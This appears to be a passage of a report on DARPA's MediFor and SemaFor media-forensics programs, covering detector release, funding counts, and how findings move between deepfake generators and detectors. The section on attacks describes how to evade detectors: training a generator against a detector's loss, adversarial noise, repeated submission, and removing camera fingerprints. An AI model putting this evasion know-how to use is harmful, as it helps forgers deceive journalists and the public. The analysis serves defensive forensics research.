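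The sponsor has changed, but most of the researchers still come from two SemaFor contractors, STR (Systems & Technology Research) and Aptima. The speech paper has nine authors, including four from STR, three from Aptima and one from the institute. The video paper has 12, including eight from those two companies and one from the institute. DARPA is also paying Aptima to find commercial uses for SemaFor's tools, so Aptima helps run contests in a market it is preparing to enter.

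This continuity has benefits, since experienced evaluators know the shortcuts detectors use to score well. It also means that a civilian host does not automatically bring a civilian agenda. Like the AI FORCE contests, each of the three SAFE contests covers a single medium, and none tests for contradictions between media or for malicious intent.

### What stayed closed

The largest missing item is Lockheed Martin's prototype, which was supposed to combine everything. The catalog has no component that merges scores, explains results to an analyst or ranks media for review.

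Turek asked for an "open, standards-based" architecture, which meant that tools from different teams had to plug into it, not that anyone had to publish the code. He required the evaluator's data to be suitable for release but set no similar requirement for the prototype. An integrated system for intelligence analysts also counts as development under the 1985 definition, so it would normally have been restricted even if DARPA had no special wish for secrecy.

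As a result, outside researchers can test individual detectors, as *Fit for Purpose* did, but they cannot test whether merging many weak detectors produces a reliable one, which was the main hypothesis behind SemaFor. They also cannot examine how the system ranks media by malice, the feature that critics feared most.

MediFor's test images are public, but it is unclear whether SemaFor's evaluator released the mixed news stories and weapons claims that Turek had planned. The catalog lists tools but no datasets. Those collections would be particularly useful because, unlike single-medium benchmarks, collections of falsified news stories with text, images and sound are uncommon.

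Detectors that researchers deliberately withheld are even harder to trace. Teams rarely announce a decision not to release a model, and a missing code link can have many causes, including a company's commercial interests, worry about misuse, personal data in the training set or a graduate student's departure. Any or none of these causes could apply to the Purdue speech detectors.

### What became of Izitru

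In 2016, DARPA planned to buy Izitru, a tool for checking whether anyone had altered a photograph, for MediFor. Hany Farid, a leading researcher in digital forensics, and Kevin Conner, a former Adobe executive, offered it through their company, Fourandsix Technologies. In its notice of the planned purchase, DARPA (2016) asked for Izitru's source code and data, a license to one patent, and integration and maintenance from October 2016 to June 2020.

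Izitru combined six forensic indicators with automated reasoning. Its database of metadata signatures covered most commercial cameras. Each device writes image files in a characteristic way, so a file whose signature doesn't match the camera it supposedly came from has probably passed through other software. Such a database takes years to assemble, which may be why DARPA preferred to buy one.

The notice shows what DARPA planned but does not prove that it signed the contract on those terms. *Truepic Acquires Image Forensics IP to Broaden Anti-Fraud Offering*, by de Crescenzo, reported that DARPA licensed Izitru in 2018, and that Truepic, the image authentication company that later bought Izitru, did the same. DARPA may have taken two years to complete the deal, or the 2018 license may have been a second agreement. A license also gives less than the "unlimited rights" DARPA had sought, which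 would have let the government use the code for any purpose and pass it on to others.

Truepic (2018) announced on 11 December 2018 that it was acquiring all of Fourandsix's software and intellectual property. Fourandsix shut down and Farid joined Truepic's board of advisors. Truepic's main business was provenance, through camera software that verifies a picture as it is taken. It planned to use Fourandsix's Izitru technology in a new product for photographs taken outside its own system. De Crescenzo reported no plan to keep Izitru's public service running. The contract DARPA had planned would have had a year and a half left, so MediFor would have needed someone else to provide the maintenance.

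If DARPA did get unlimited rights, it could have published the code after Izitru changed hands. The SemaFor catalog does not include it, although it lists two other tools from MediFor's time. At most, DARPA missed a chance to preserve Izitru. The episode gives little support to the idea that the Pentagon took a public tool out of circulation, because the proposed purchase left Fourandsix free to keep selling Izitru and a private sale ended the tool's independence.

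### Counting papers by funder

Publication counts can suggest what share of the open research had defense funding. In October 2021, the Scopus database held 311 English-language records on deepfakes. The National Natural Science Foundation of China had funded 30 of them, more than any other organization. DARPA came second with 22, followed by China's National Key Research and Development Program with 13. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the US National Science Foundation had 12 each.

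Adding these figures together could count some papers twice, because a paper may credit both DARPA and the Air Force, which managed many of DARPA's awards. The two US defense agencies therefore supported between 22 and 34 papers in total (7 to 11 percent). The two Chinese state funders supported between 30 and 43 (10 to 14 percent), since their papers may also overlap. Both Chinese funders are civilian bodies, so this is not a comparison between two militaries.

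The counts understate DARPA's share of technical work, since the 311 records include papers on law, ethics and theater. The counts also begin in 2018 and depend on the word "deepfake", so they leave out much of MediFor's research on spliced photographs and camera identification.

The 2021 figures are also old, so they cover only the beginning of SemaFor's output and miss most of the growth in the field. In *Unveiling Trends in Deepfake Research*, Paul and Dutta (2025) found 1,548 publications from 2018 to 2023, more than two-thirds of them from 2022 and 2023. Later studies mainly count papers by country, which cannot replace a count by funder because a Chinese paper need not have a Chinese state grant. Paul and Dutta credited China with 385 papers, the United States with 258 and India with 223, and they listed funding patterns among the subjects that still need study.

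*A Contemporary and Comprehensive Bibliometric Exposition on Deepfake Research and Trends* (AbdulQudus, Amodu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,412 publications and found that China had more papers than the United States but fewer citations. China's 408 papers had 4,403 citations, or about 11 each, while the 319 American papers had 6,259, or about 20 each. The study names the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the Defense Department among the main American funders but does not break down citations by funder.

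The difference between institutions is even larger. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published the most papers, 45, which received 487 citations. The University of Naples Federico II, which ran projects under both MediFor and SemaFor, published only nine papers but received 1,143 citations. The State University of New York at Albany received the most citations, 1,495, also from nine papers.

Datasets account for many of the citations to the field's five most cited authors. Their two most cited papers introduced Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++, both on NIST's list of datasets from DARPA-funded researchers. Anyone who tests a detector on such a dataset normally cites the paper that introduced it. Christian Riess, a German co-author of FaceForensics++, has 1,153 citations from just three papers in the study.

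A count by funder records each of these datasets as a single paper. A researcher in China who uses a state grant to train a detector on FaceForensics++ will acknowledge the Chinese funder and cite the dataset. The count lists that paper only under the Chinese funder, although DARPA helped pay for work that shaped what the detector learned to recognize. A better measure would count the papers that train or test on datasets from DARPA-funded researchers. It would still overstate DARPA's effect, because FaceForensics had other sponsors and many users would otherwise have used another face-swap dataset.

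Publication counts also miss work that never became a paper, such as Lockheed Martin's prototype, software that funded teams delivered only to the government, and any classified work. Companies usually depend less on publishing than universities do, so a program that paid mostly companies could have few papers in Scopus and still be the field's largest funder.

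## How findings move between detectors and generators

Once researchers publish a detector, forgers can learn which trace it looks for and try to remove it, and companies that make generators can treat the trace as a fault to fix. Findings also move from generators to detectors, because researchers need fakes to train and test a detector, and the most useful fakes come from the newest generators. The records show far more movement in this direction, partly because forensic researchers write down where their fakes came from and forgers seldom write anything down.

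### How a detector can train a generator

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the output is from what they want. For a generator of faces, the loss might measure how much its pictures differ from photographs. A developer who also wants the pictures to pass a detector can add a term:

−λ·log(1 − D(x))

Here x is a generated picture, D(x) is the detector's probability that x is fake, and λ weights this term relative to picture quality. With λ at 1 and natural logarithms, the term is about 3.0 for a picture that the detector scores at 95 percent, 0.7 at 50 percent and 0.05 at 5 percent. Training lowers the total loss, so it moves the generator toward pictures that the detector scores as authentic. The term rises more steeply as D(x) approaches 1, so training pushes hardest against the pictures that the detector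 scores as most likely to be fake.

The training software needs to know how D(x) would change if each pixel changed slightly. It can calculate this exactly if it has the detector's weights. A developer who can only submit pictures and see their scores has to estimate it from many scores. A developer who has only a published description has to build a substitute detector, which may not behave like the original. How researchers release a detector therefore matters at least as much as whether they publish a paper about it.

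GANs have a version of this mechanism built in, because the generator trains against a rival network called the discriminator (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*). Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) concluded in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that thousands of engineers are working to defeat detection, whether they mean to or not. David Gunning, a DARPA program manager, said that a GAN given every known detection technique could theoretically pass them all, and that nobody knew whether there was a limit (Knight, 2018, *The US Military is Funding an Effort to Catch Deepfakes*).

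In practice, a GAN's discriminator misses many faint statistical traces in generated images, which is why forensic detectors could identify those images. A forensic detector can therefore give a generator information that its discriminator lacks.

A lower detector score doesn't necessarily mean a better fake. The generator might lower the score by fixing a real fault, such as mismatched earrings, or by adding a faint pattern that misleads this one detector but that no person would notice. Adding such a pattern doesn't make the picture more convincing to people, and a different detector may still catch it.

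### What attacks on detectors have shown

Verdoliva reported a typical experiment in 2020. The fakes were videos altered with Face2Face, which transfers one person's expressions to another person's face. The attack added faint noise, calculated to mislead the detector, to the face alone. The table gives the detector's accuracy. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Video quality | No attack | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
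|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 99.9% | 80.4% | 56.4% | 52.2% |
| Lightly compressed | 98.1% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 82.0% |
| Heavily compressed | 87.8% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 80.3% |

On uncompressed video, the strong attack reduced a nearly perfect detector to 52 percent, about the level of guessing. Heavy compression lowered the detector's score by 12 points before any attack, but it also erased much of the attacker's noise, so the strong attack lowered the score by only another 7.5 points. Platforms compress most of what people upload, so the result on uncompressed video probably exaggerates how easily a posted video would escape detection. An attacker who planned for compression might do better, and Gazis and colleagues list such attacks among the threats that future tests should cover.

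Verdoliva also noted that noise designed against one network generally did not fool a network with a different design, which is an argument for keeping a detector's weights private. Later research on watermarks weakens that argument somewhat. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks in which researchers trained several stand-ins for a watermark reader and used them to defeat the real one without any access to it. Watermark readers detect a deliberately added signal, so the result may not fully apply to forensic detectors.

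Detectors also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to evade them. Gazis and colleagues report that one recent detector, DFDT, reached an AUC of about 99 percent on two curated collections but only 80 to 81 percent on WildDeepfake, a collection of videos from the internet. The people who made those videos were probably not trying to beat DFDT in particular. Differences in generators, cameras and compression can cause a drop of that size on their own, so poor results on fakes found in circulation are weak evidence that forgers have learned from forensic papers.

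### The eye-blink detector

The blink detector is a good test case because its clue was easy to understand. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, wrote in Scientific American that his team developed it in early 2018, only months after the first deepfakes caught public attention. According to the technology site TechSpot, the team made about 50 fake videos and tried traditional forensic methods on them, with patchy results. Then they noticed that the people in the fakes hardly ever blinked, and that the few blinks looked unnatural. Nearly all the pictures used to train the generator showed people with their eyes open.

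According to Lyu, the researchers found the flaw by running a generator themselves. It's much harder to show that the finding then helped forgers. Lyu said at the time that a forger could beat the method by including pictures of the person blinking. He later recalled that, within weeks of posting a draft of the paper, his team received anonymous emails with links to fake videos whose subjects blinked more normally.

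The timing suggests that the paper influenced generators, but there is almost no other evidence. Nobody knows who sent the emails or whether they had changed a generator because of the paper. Anyone watching an early deepfake could see the staring eyes, and a developer who used more varied pictures would have fixed the problem without having heard of Lyu. Showing that the paper mattered would require a generator whose makers cited it or said they had changed their data because of it.

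Lyu's next decision, to decline to describe a more effective technique his team had, is better documented. "We have a little advantage over the forgers right now," he said, in remarks that the security company Sophos also quoted. TechSpot reported the research as part of the Pentagon's work on deepfakes, but by Lyu's account the team itself chose to hold back, and only temporarily. Gazis and colleagues still list unnatural blinking among the signals that detectors use, though as a classic example rather than a recent one.

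### The contest of 2018

In May 2018 Knight reported that DARPA would bring leading forensics experts together that summer to compete to make the most convincing AI-generated video, images and audio. They would also try to build tools to detect these fakes. If the contest went as described, the same DARPA-funded people would have worked on both generation and detection, and techniques could have passed in either direction.

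Knight was describing a plan, however. NIST's record of that year's evaluation covers five tasks and two challenges, none of which gave credit for making a fake. One of the challenges concerned GAN images and video, and Lee and colleagues believed it was the first of its kind in any forensic evaluation. NIST let entrants use the generator to develop their detectors.

Researchers used the NIST image sets almost at once. *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues* (2018) tested two detection methods on them, one based on color histograms and the other on counts of saturated pixels. One set contained crops that were either wholly generated or not generated at all. The other consisted mostly of camera photographs in which a generated face had replaced a real one. This is strong evidence that findings moved from generators to detectors, because the paper names the images it used.

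Developers could have read the same paper and corrected their generator's colors. That would be very hard to trace, since a developer who adjusts colors to make pictures look better has no reason to cite a forensic paper. The lack of citations in generator research therefore doesn't rule out influence, but there is little evidence for it.

### SemaFor's challenge teams

SemaFor made supplying fakes a contractual duty. DARPA (2021) named five organizations to lead the teams that would study threats and devise challenge problems: Accenture Federal Services, Google with the contractor Carahsoft, New York University, NVIDIA, and Systems & Technology Research (STR). Google was to advise on threats to large internet platforms. NVIDIA, whose researchers had built the StyleGAN series of face generators, was to provide media generation algorithms and advise on what its future hardware might make possible.

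DARPA wanted the detection teams to learn where generators fail, and Turek said the program aimed to "explore the failure modes where current techniques for synthesizing media break down". His diagram of the planned system included a store of these failures for the detectors to use. A list of a generator's failures would be just as useful to the people who make the generator, and one such company, NVIDIA, was in the program. This is the most plausible way SemaFor could have improved generators, but the published accounts from DARPA and NVIDIA do not describe any such use.

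STR, a challenge team, made a set of edited faces by taking existing photographs and applying two editing methods that other researchers had already published (DeCann and Trapeznikov, 2022, *Comprehensive Dataset of Face Manipulations for Development and Evaluation of Forensic Tools*). The first part has 6,846 training images and 7,644 test images, with edits such as adding a smile or making a person look older. The test images include three edits that entrants never saw in training: purple hair, an angry expression, and a resemblance to Taylor Swift. The second part has photographs of whole scenes, in which the edited area is typically 8 to 20 percent of the picture.

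STR asked entrants to identify the kind of edit and, in the whole scenes, its location, hoping to move the field beyond deciding whether a picture was fake. Findings here moved from generators to detectors. The evidence for this is very strong, because DeCann and Trapeznikov name both editing methods and cite the SemaFor contract. A forger would have gained little from the dataset, since the editing tools were already public.

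A later STR dataset is a less clear-cut case. For *Comprehensive Dataset of Synthetic and Manipulated Overhead Imagery* (2023), researchers used diffusion models to make fake satellite images, arguing that somebody would eventually use such forgeries for disinformation. They noted that high-quality fakes of this kind were scarce, which had kept forensic research focused on ordinary photographs. The project's website, *Synthetic and Manipulated Overhead Imagery For Forensics Research*, shows images in which the software repainted only the buildings and roads, or only the greenery and water, and others that simulate natural disasters. The researchers did this work under the same DARPA contract.

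In this project, forensics funding paid for a kind of fake that others had barely attempted. The project shows what diffusion models can do with maps and terrain, and a state that wanted to fake a satellite image could learn from it. But such a state would probably have its own imagery and engineers, so defenders seem to gain more.

### NVIDIA and StyleGAN3

The best-documented exchange concerns StyleGAN3, a face generator that NVIDIA released in 2021. SemaFor's managers wanted to know whether detectors could catch images from a generator they hadn't been trained on, as they would need to if an adversary built its own. Public generators were unsuitable because a team might already have trained on their output, but StyleGAN3 had not yet been released.

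*How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* (Luebke, 2021) gives NVIDIA's account. The company shared StyleGAN3 images with forensic researchers, along with 27,000 real photographs from the same collection as its training images. It had never released those photographs, so the detectors could not have been trained on them. Using real photographs from the same collection also made it harder for a detector to score well by picking up incidental differences between sources. A detector called GAN-Scanner reached up to 95 percent accuracy, and one from the Politecnico di Milano reached an AUC of 99.9 percent.

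Christodorescu and colleagues, who include Turek, add that NVIDIA held back StyleGAN3 until the detectors were ready, and that both came out on the same day. They do not say how long the delay was, and Luebke does not mention one. If Turek's account is right, a forensics program affected when a generator reached the public, which is different from helping to improve the generator.

The two accounts agree on the main facts, but both come from organizations with an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. The result was also easier to achieve than it sounds, because earlier StyleGAN generators were public and detectors could be trained on images somewhat similar to StyleGAN3's. The high scores did not carry over to the very different generators that followed, and SemaFor detectors later performed near chance on political deepfakes.

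Information moved from NVIDIA, which made StyleGAN3, to the detectors' makers. Edward Delp, who led Purdue's team, praised NVIDIA's "early access" approach and said it had produced better and more robust detectors. There is no comparable account of NVIDIA changing StyleGAN3 because of what the detectors found. Luebke describes the testing of detectors as part of SemaFor and StyleGAN3 itself as a product of NVIDIA's own research. But publishing the detectors gave everyone else the means to train a generator against them.

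Contact between the two groups continued. Cozzolino, Nagano and colleagues described a 2022 contest on recognizing synthetic images. The organizers supplied training images from five known generators, including StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, then tested entrants on images from generators they had not named. Koki Nagano works at NVIDIA, and his co-authors Davide Cozzolino and Luisa Verdoliva work at Naples.

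### Laboratories that worked on both sides

Some researchers have worked on both generating and detecting manipulated faces. Justus Thies and Matthias Nießner helped create Face2Face in 2016 and NeuralTextures in 2019, which both alter a person's expression in a video. They also helped create FaceForensics and FaceForensics++, the face benchmarks discussed earlier. FaceForensics++ contains 1,000 original videos and 4,000 manipulated ones made with four tools, including Face2Face and NeuralTextures.

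The movement from generation to detection is documented here. Laboratories that had built the generation tools knew how to run them well and could supply thousands of videos, which outsiders would have struggled to do in 2018. This may be one reason so much later research concerned faces, since the people best placed to build a large benchmark happened to be experts in faces.

There is also some evidence of movement in the other direction. The 2018 FaceForensics paper offered its data as a benchmark both for detecting forgeries and for making them harder to distinguish from authentic video, for example by training a network to refine the forged faces. DARPA was one of several sponsors of the dataset, so money for forensics did contribute to research on better forgery. The contribution was small, and Face2Face had appeared two years earlier, so the dataset is not evidence that DARPA created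 the laboratory's interest in generation.

### Military demand for synthetic media

Parts of the US military also want to make synthetic media. The Intercept reported in March 2023 that US Special Operations Command had listed next-generation deepfake technology for influence operations among the technologies it was seeking. In October 2024 the same outlet reported that Joint Special Operations Command wanted tools for creating online personas of nonexistent people, with pictures, video and sound. Both reports describe requests, which show interest but not that anyone delivered or used such tools.

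Neither request has any demonstrated link to MediFor or SemaFor. In its published plans, DARPA treats the fakes made by funded teams as test material for detectors. By the time of the requests, companies were already selling realistic faces and cloned voices, so a command that wanted a false persona had little need for forensic research. The requests do weaken the Pentagon's claim to be purely a defender in this field. A military that makes fakes has an interest in knowing which ones detectors miss, and a forensic program would be a natural place to find out, but that isn't evidence that anyone sought this information from MediFor or SemaFor.

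DeepMedia, a small company, works on both generation and detection. In *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023), its slides for NIST's Open Media Forensics Challenge, the company said that it generates lifelike synthetic audio and video for translating speech between languages and detects manipulated media made by US adversaries. It also listed a research agreement with the Air Force Research Laboratory that it valued at $25 million. That figure can't be what the Air Force paid, because the agreement was a cooperative one, like DARPA's with the Digital Safety Research Institute.

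The Pentagon hired DeepMedia to detect deepfakes and so counter Russian and Chinese information warfare, according to the contract's purpose as quoted in Fox Business' *Pentagon turns to AI to help detect deepfakes*. The company's generator could supply its detector with training data in many languages, which English-only SemaFor could not. The generator could also learn from the detector's results. DeepMedia did not say whether its generator does either, and the slides were a sales pitch.

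### Would generators have improved as fast anyway?

Most of the improvement in generators probably had little to do with forensic research. Developers already had reasons to fix visible faults, which film studios, artists and phone app users all dislike. StyleGAN3's main advance was to remove aliasing, a distortion that often becomes visible when a picture rotates or moves, and NVIDIA did this using principles from signal processing.

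Diffusion models are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. They learn to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, without training against a detector. If they were the biggest advance of the period, published detectors cannot have been the main cause of progress.

A film studio has no reason to care whether a picture contains the right invisible traces, such as sensor noise. People who remove or imitate these traces are nearly always trying to get past a detector, and they rely on forensic research to know which traces count. Verdoliva describes methods that strip a camera's noise fingerprint from a picture or insert another camera's, and others that remove the marks a GAN leaves. These methods would make little sense without the earlier forensic work, and they are the best evidence that findings pass from detection to evasion.

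Much of the research on evading detectors comes from forensics researchers, who attack detectors to find their weaknesses. Verdoliva considered this work valuable because it had led to more robust detectors, and then to more powerful attacks. How far ordinary forgers have adopted these methods is unclear. They may have had little reason to, since detectors often miss fakes that nobody has disguised.

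DARPA's money may therefore have somewhat sped up the development of ways to evade detectors, but it probably did little to make synthetic pictures more convincing to people. This conclusion would change if a leading generator turned out to have been trained with a DARPA-funded detector and its makers reported that people found the results more realistic.

### Whether to release detectors

The more people can use a detector, the more easily forgers can get around it, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues call the detection dilemma. They distinguish five levels of detector exposure, whose consequences differ considerably.

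| What the owner allows | What a forger can do |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the trained detector | Train a generator against it, or hide the traces it uses |
| Anyone can submit unlimited media and see the result | Keep altering a fake until one version passes |
| Anyone can read the design, without the trained weights | Rebuild it, given enough skill, data and computing power |
| Approved users can submit a limited amount | Steal or borrow an approved account |
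| Only the owner can use it, in secret | Very little, though the detector still fails on unfamiliar fakes |

The method in the second row, repeated submission, can defeat even an excellent detector. If a detector misses one altered version in every 1,000, someone will need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one past it. This estimate treats the attempts as independent, but versions of the same video resemble one another, so the true number could be much larger or smaller. Limiting how often a person may submit media still makes sense.

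The framework is based on reasoning and consultation rather than measurement. Leibowicz and colleagues held three one-hour workshops with ten people from news organizations, technology companies, research and human rights work, and used invented characters to think through each case. One character, a military intelligence engineer with a large staff, can rebuild almost any published detector. Another is a teenager who uses phone apps to embarrass schoolmates and won't try to rebuild one. A researcher's decision most affects people between these two, such as a hobbyist who builds the latest research into free software that the teenager can then use.

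#### Openness

The case for openness is that other people can check a detector only if they can run it. Because three SemaFor detectors were available to outsiders, *Fit for Purpose* could show how badly they performed. Fact-checkers in poor countries also can't use a detector that only rich companies and governments have. In 2024 DARPA called on companies and academic researchers to build on what the programs had produced, which they can do only if they have access to it.

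The drawback of publishing a detector is that it becomes a fixed target. A discriminator improves along with its generator, but a detector in an online catalog doesn't change after release unless someone pays to update it. The detectors in SemaFor's catalog were not updated, and anyone could still train generators against them.

#### Tiered access

Leibowicz and colleagues favor "goldilocks exposure", a middle level of access to detectors. A few trusted organizations would share the strongest detectors. Civil society groups would get weaker versions and give limited access to journalists and other users they had vetted. Particularly harmful items could be sent on for checking with stronger detectors. Leibowicz and colleagues also suggest that researchers could share the strongest trained detectors privately instead of publishing them, as researchers already do with some datasets.

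The plan depends on who does the vetting and who pays for it. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that without enough money, people in poorer countries would be left out. The plan also depends on keeping accounts secure. In one of their scenarios, a government obtains a reporter's password and uses it to test a propaganda video before releasing it, and the detector's owner notices only because use suddenly rises.

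The StyleGAN3 test was a form of tiered access applied to a generator. NVIDIA gave the pictures to selected researchers before releasing the generator to everyone. This gave defenders a head start without permanently restricting access, but it depended on a company's willingness to wait.

#### Secrecy

Lyu's argument for secrecy is that a small advantage is worth keeping. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that efforts against fraud have often relied on a period of obscurity, and they think security researchers who reject secrecy on principle forget this. Keeping the software secret is not enough, because when a platform removes a fake as soon as someone posts it, the forger learns that the detector caught it. A delayed response, or one that does not identify the item, reveals less.

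Keeping a detector secret does not make it accurate, however. In Facebook's detection contest, the system that ranked first on the company's own fakes was right about 83 percent of the time. On videos from real users, it was right about 57 percent of the time and ranked 905th, even though nobody had made those videos to beat it. A secret detector might have the same weakness without its owner knowing, and a newsroom that relied on one could not explain its results to readers.

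Hany Farid told the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, as Futurism reported, that forgers will always be able to make a convincing fake, but that good forensics means doing so takes more time, effort, skill and risk. On that view, a published detector is still worth having if it stops people who won't put in the effort, even though a determined state will get past it.

Publication also weakens some detection methods less than others. Christodorescu and colleagues describe models that learn how one person's head and face move from about an hour of authentic video. Researchers can publish how such a model works while the person it protects keeps the trained copy private. A forger then learns that mannerisms matter, but not which of a generator's faults to correct. The method suits presidents and generals much better than private citizens, who rarely have an hour of suitable video or anyone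 to train a model for them.

DARPA released algorithms publicly and kept controlled versions for government use. Intelligence analysts who run a private version offline reveal almost nothing to forgers, but a newsroom using the free version lacks that protection. The agency's decision to publish therefore did little harm to its main users, and most of the risk that forgers would adapt fell on civilians who depended on the public tools.

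## Civilian funders, other countries and the harms people report

Civilian programs of the same years are the closest available comparison for testing whether defense money skewed media forensics. Their funders mostly wanted to help journalists, platforms or police rather than intelligence analysts, but many still paid for detectors much like DARPA's.

### National Science Foundation grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded general-purpose detectors while SemaFor was running. In 2020 it awarded nearly $1.2 million to the University of Missouri and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, according to Route Fifty's *Real-time deepfake detection that keeps getting better* (2020). The researchers wanted a detector that could start from a few examples and learn new deepfake techniques over time. Vanderbilt University's *Self-Learning and Self-Evolving Detection of Altered, Deceptive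 Images and Videos* describes what appears to be the same project and calls the detector DeepDetect. SemaFor's managers were also concerned about unfamiliar generators when they tested detectors on StyleGAN3. But DeepDetect was meant to work in real time and stop fakes from spreading, which platforms need more than analysts do.

Other NSF grants funded work that DARPA largely did not. Siwei Lyu, who had led the research on blinking, received $500,000 for a project described in the University at Buffalo's *Combating AI Synthesized Media Beyond Detection*. One part traces a fake to the model that made it. Two other parts, unlike detection, take effect before a fake exists. According to the University at Buffalo, the researchers planned to contaminate training data so that any resulting deepfake carries a trace, and to "poison" the data so that the generator learns poorly. If poisoning worked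 on ordinary photographs, people could protect their pictures before posting them.

The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) studied listeners as well as software. UMBC's *Can you catch a deepfake?* describes a two-year, $300,000 grant for research on audio deepfakes. A later award is paying for shared research infrastructure, which UMBC justified by citing identity theft and financial scams along with disinformation.

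The NSF project closest to SemaFor's integrated system is Varuna, a platform for journalists and forensic analysts. SemaFor's system was to merge the scores of many detectors and rank media for review. A Varuna user imports a file, learns which tools are likely to suit it, and chooses among them. The team planned extensive interviews with users to shape the design, and games to train them. The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) leads the project and holds $1,125,000 of its $1.5 million. NSF lists $225,000 for Michigan State University, which leaves about $150,000 for the University of Mississippi.

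These four awards total about $3.5 million over several years. DARPA budgeted more than eight times that for MediFor in fiscal 2018 alone. NSF made other grants in the field, so the real gap was smaller, but a laboratory that wanted a large team would still have had good reason to seek DARPA funding.

### The 2025 cancellations

Civilian funding changed abruptly in April 2025, when NSF (2025) announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe on" Americans' speech rights. Within days it had canceled about 430 grants worth $328 million, on subjects including deepfake detection, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). In *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, Myers (2025) reported a count of more than 1,400 canceled grants,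 worth over $1 billion, by mid-May. None of the grant summaries that the New York Times reviewed called for censorship.

One canceled RIT grant was for a tool to detect AI-generated videos and photographs. Myers did not name the grant, and it may not have been Varuna, because RIT's deepfake researchers have had other NSF funding. NSF has listed Michigan State's share of Varuna as active until September 2027, so the whole project probably did not end, but RIT's share could have been canceled.

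A federal court in California issued an injunction in June 2025 that led NSF to reinstate some awards. The disruption continued into 2026. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks canceled research grants, reported that NSF had not updated its public list of terminations since June 2025. Its *NSF grant data update* (2026) put the unspent money in terminated grants at $762 million and described a new round of cancellations. The money and the cancellations cover all subjects, and deepfake research is a small part of them.

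The official reason for the cuts resembles an objection critics raised to SemaFor in 2019, that government-funded software would judge what Americans say. SemaFor had already ended on schedule, so the cuts affected civilian researchers instead. Any difference between defense and civilian research after April 2025 may reflect these cancellations more than anything DARPA did, so 2016 to 2024 is the fairer period for comparing the two.

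### The European Union's verification projects

The European Union began with journalists' everyday work. It funded InVID, a project on checking amateur video, under a 2015 call for proposals listed by CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. DARPA announced MediFor the same year. InVID's researchers built four tools, including a dashboard for following stories across social networks and a browser plugin for verifying videos. "Journalists are still responsible for verifying content," the coordinator, Vasileios Mezaris, told CORDIS, adding that journalists found the task much faster with the tools.

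Its successor, WeVerify, built a database of more than 60,000 debunked claims, which users could search in several languages or by picture (CORDIS describes the final prototype). Searching it can catch a common deception that detectors miss. An old, unaltered photograph of a flood with a false date should pass a detector, but a search may find an article that already debunked it. NIST's event verification task under MediFor addressed the same kind of deception but attracted few teams.

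WeVerify planned for more than 2,700 users of the existing plugin to help test its results, according to CORDIS. DW Innovation, a unit of the German public broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reported that the plugin had 57,000 weekly users by February 2022. No tool in SemaFor's public catalog has a comparable record of everyday use. The comparison somewhat favors the EU because the plugin was a finished product that reporters could install, while most of the catalog is research code.

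The next project, vera.ai, ended in late 2025 after just over three years. According to CORDIS, journalists at Deutsche Welle and the news agency AFP were to test the results, along with outside fact-checkers and the plugin's users. CORDIS's *vera.ai* also lists work on deepfake analysis across several media and on methods for spotting accounts that share material in a coordinated way. European money therefore paid for detectors too, but as one tool among several. DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* stresses that this was a research project and that its 14 partners did not intend everything to become a product. Much the same was true of SemaFor's researchers.

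### Britain, Facebook and China

Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, ran a Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2024 with the government's science department and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. In February 2026 the government said it would work with Microsoft and others on a framework for testing detectors against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. These tests focus on crimes, whereas SemaFor's schedule went from news articles to social media posts to weapons claims. The detectors may be much the same, but vendors whose tools have to pass the British tests have a reason to collect different training data.

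Facebook's earlier contest of the same name, in 2019 and 2020, is the clearest case of a company choosing general detection. Facebook put more than $10 million into it and asked entrants to detect face-swapped videos, which a platform might need to find among a vast number of uploads. Nine experts advised on how to run the contest and, according to Leibowicz and colleagues, called for journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups to have more access to detection tools. Facebook had its own reasons to choose face-swaps, so the subject did not need a military sponsor to become popular. But the contest came after FaceForensics++, so it does not prove that the field would have gone the same way without DARPA.

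Chinese state funders paid for a large share of the published research, but their aims and intended users are harder to establish. China's regulations give some indication of what the government wants. Christodorescu and colleagues describe rules on deepfakes from 2022 and on generative models from 2023, the second meant to control content at its source. Companies that offer generative AI to the public are liable for what their models produce and must report illegal content. A government with those powers has less need to work out afterwards who made a fake, at least inside its own borders, but it would still need detectors for foreign material and for people who break the rules. The regulations don't establish researchers' motives, and a professor with a state grant may have chosen a topic without any thought of censorship.

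### What follows if civilian funders chose the same tools

| Program | Intended users | What distinguished its approach |
|---|---|---|
| MediFor and SemaFor | Intelligence analysts, the military, police | Attribution, judgments of intent, ranking of large collections |
| DeepDetect (NSF) | Anyone trying to stop a fake from spreading | Learning new fakes from few examples |
| Varuna (NSF) | Journalists and forensic analysts | Helping users choose and understand tools |
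| InVID, WeVerify, vera.ai (EU) | Journalists and fact-checkers | Searching earlier debunks, tracking coordinated accounts |
| Home Office work | Police and other public bodies | Tests organized around crimes |
| Facebook's contest | Platforms | Large-scale detection of face-swaps |

If civilian funders had all paid mainly for general detectors, defense priorities would explain little about that choice, and the causes would more likely be ones that affect everyone, such as the available data and the ease of publishing a better score. If civilian funders had avoided general detectors, the case that military funding skewed research would be stronger but still incomplete, because DARPA might have added detectors to a field that would have done its other work anyway. Showing skew would require evidence that DARPA's money drew people away from other work.

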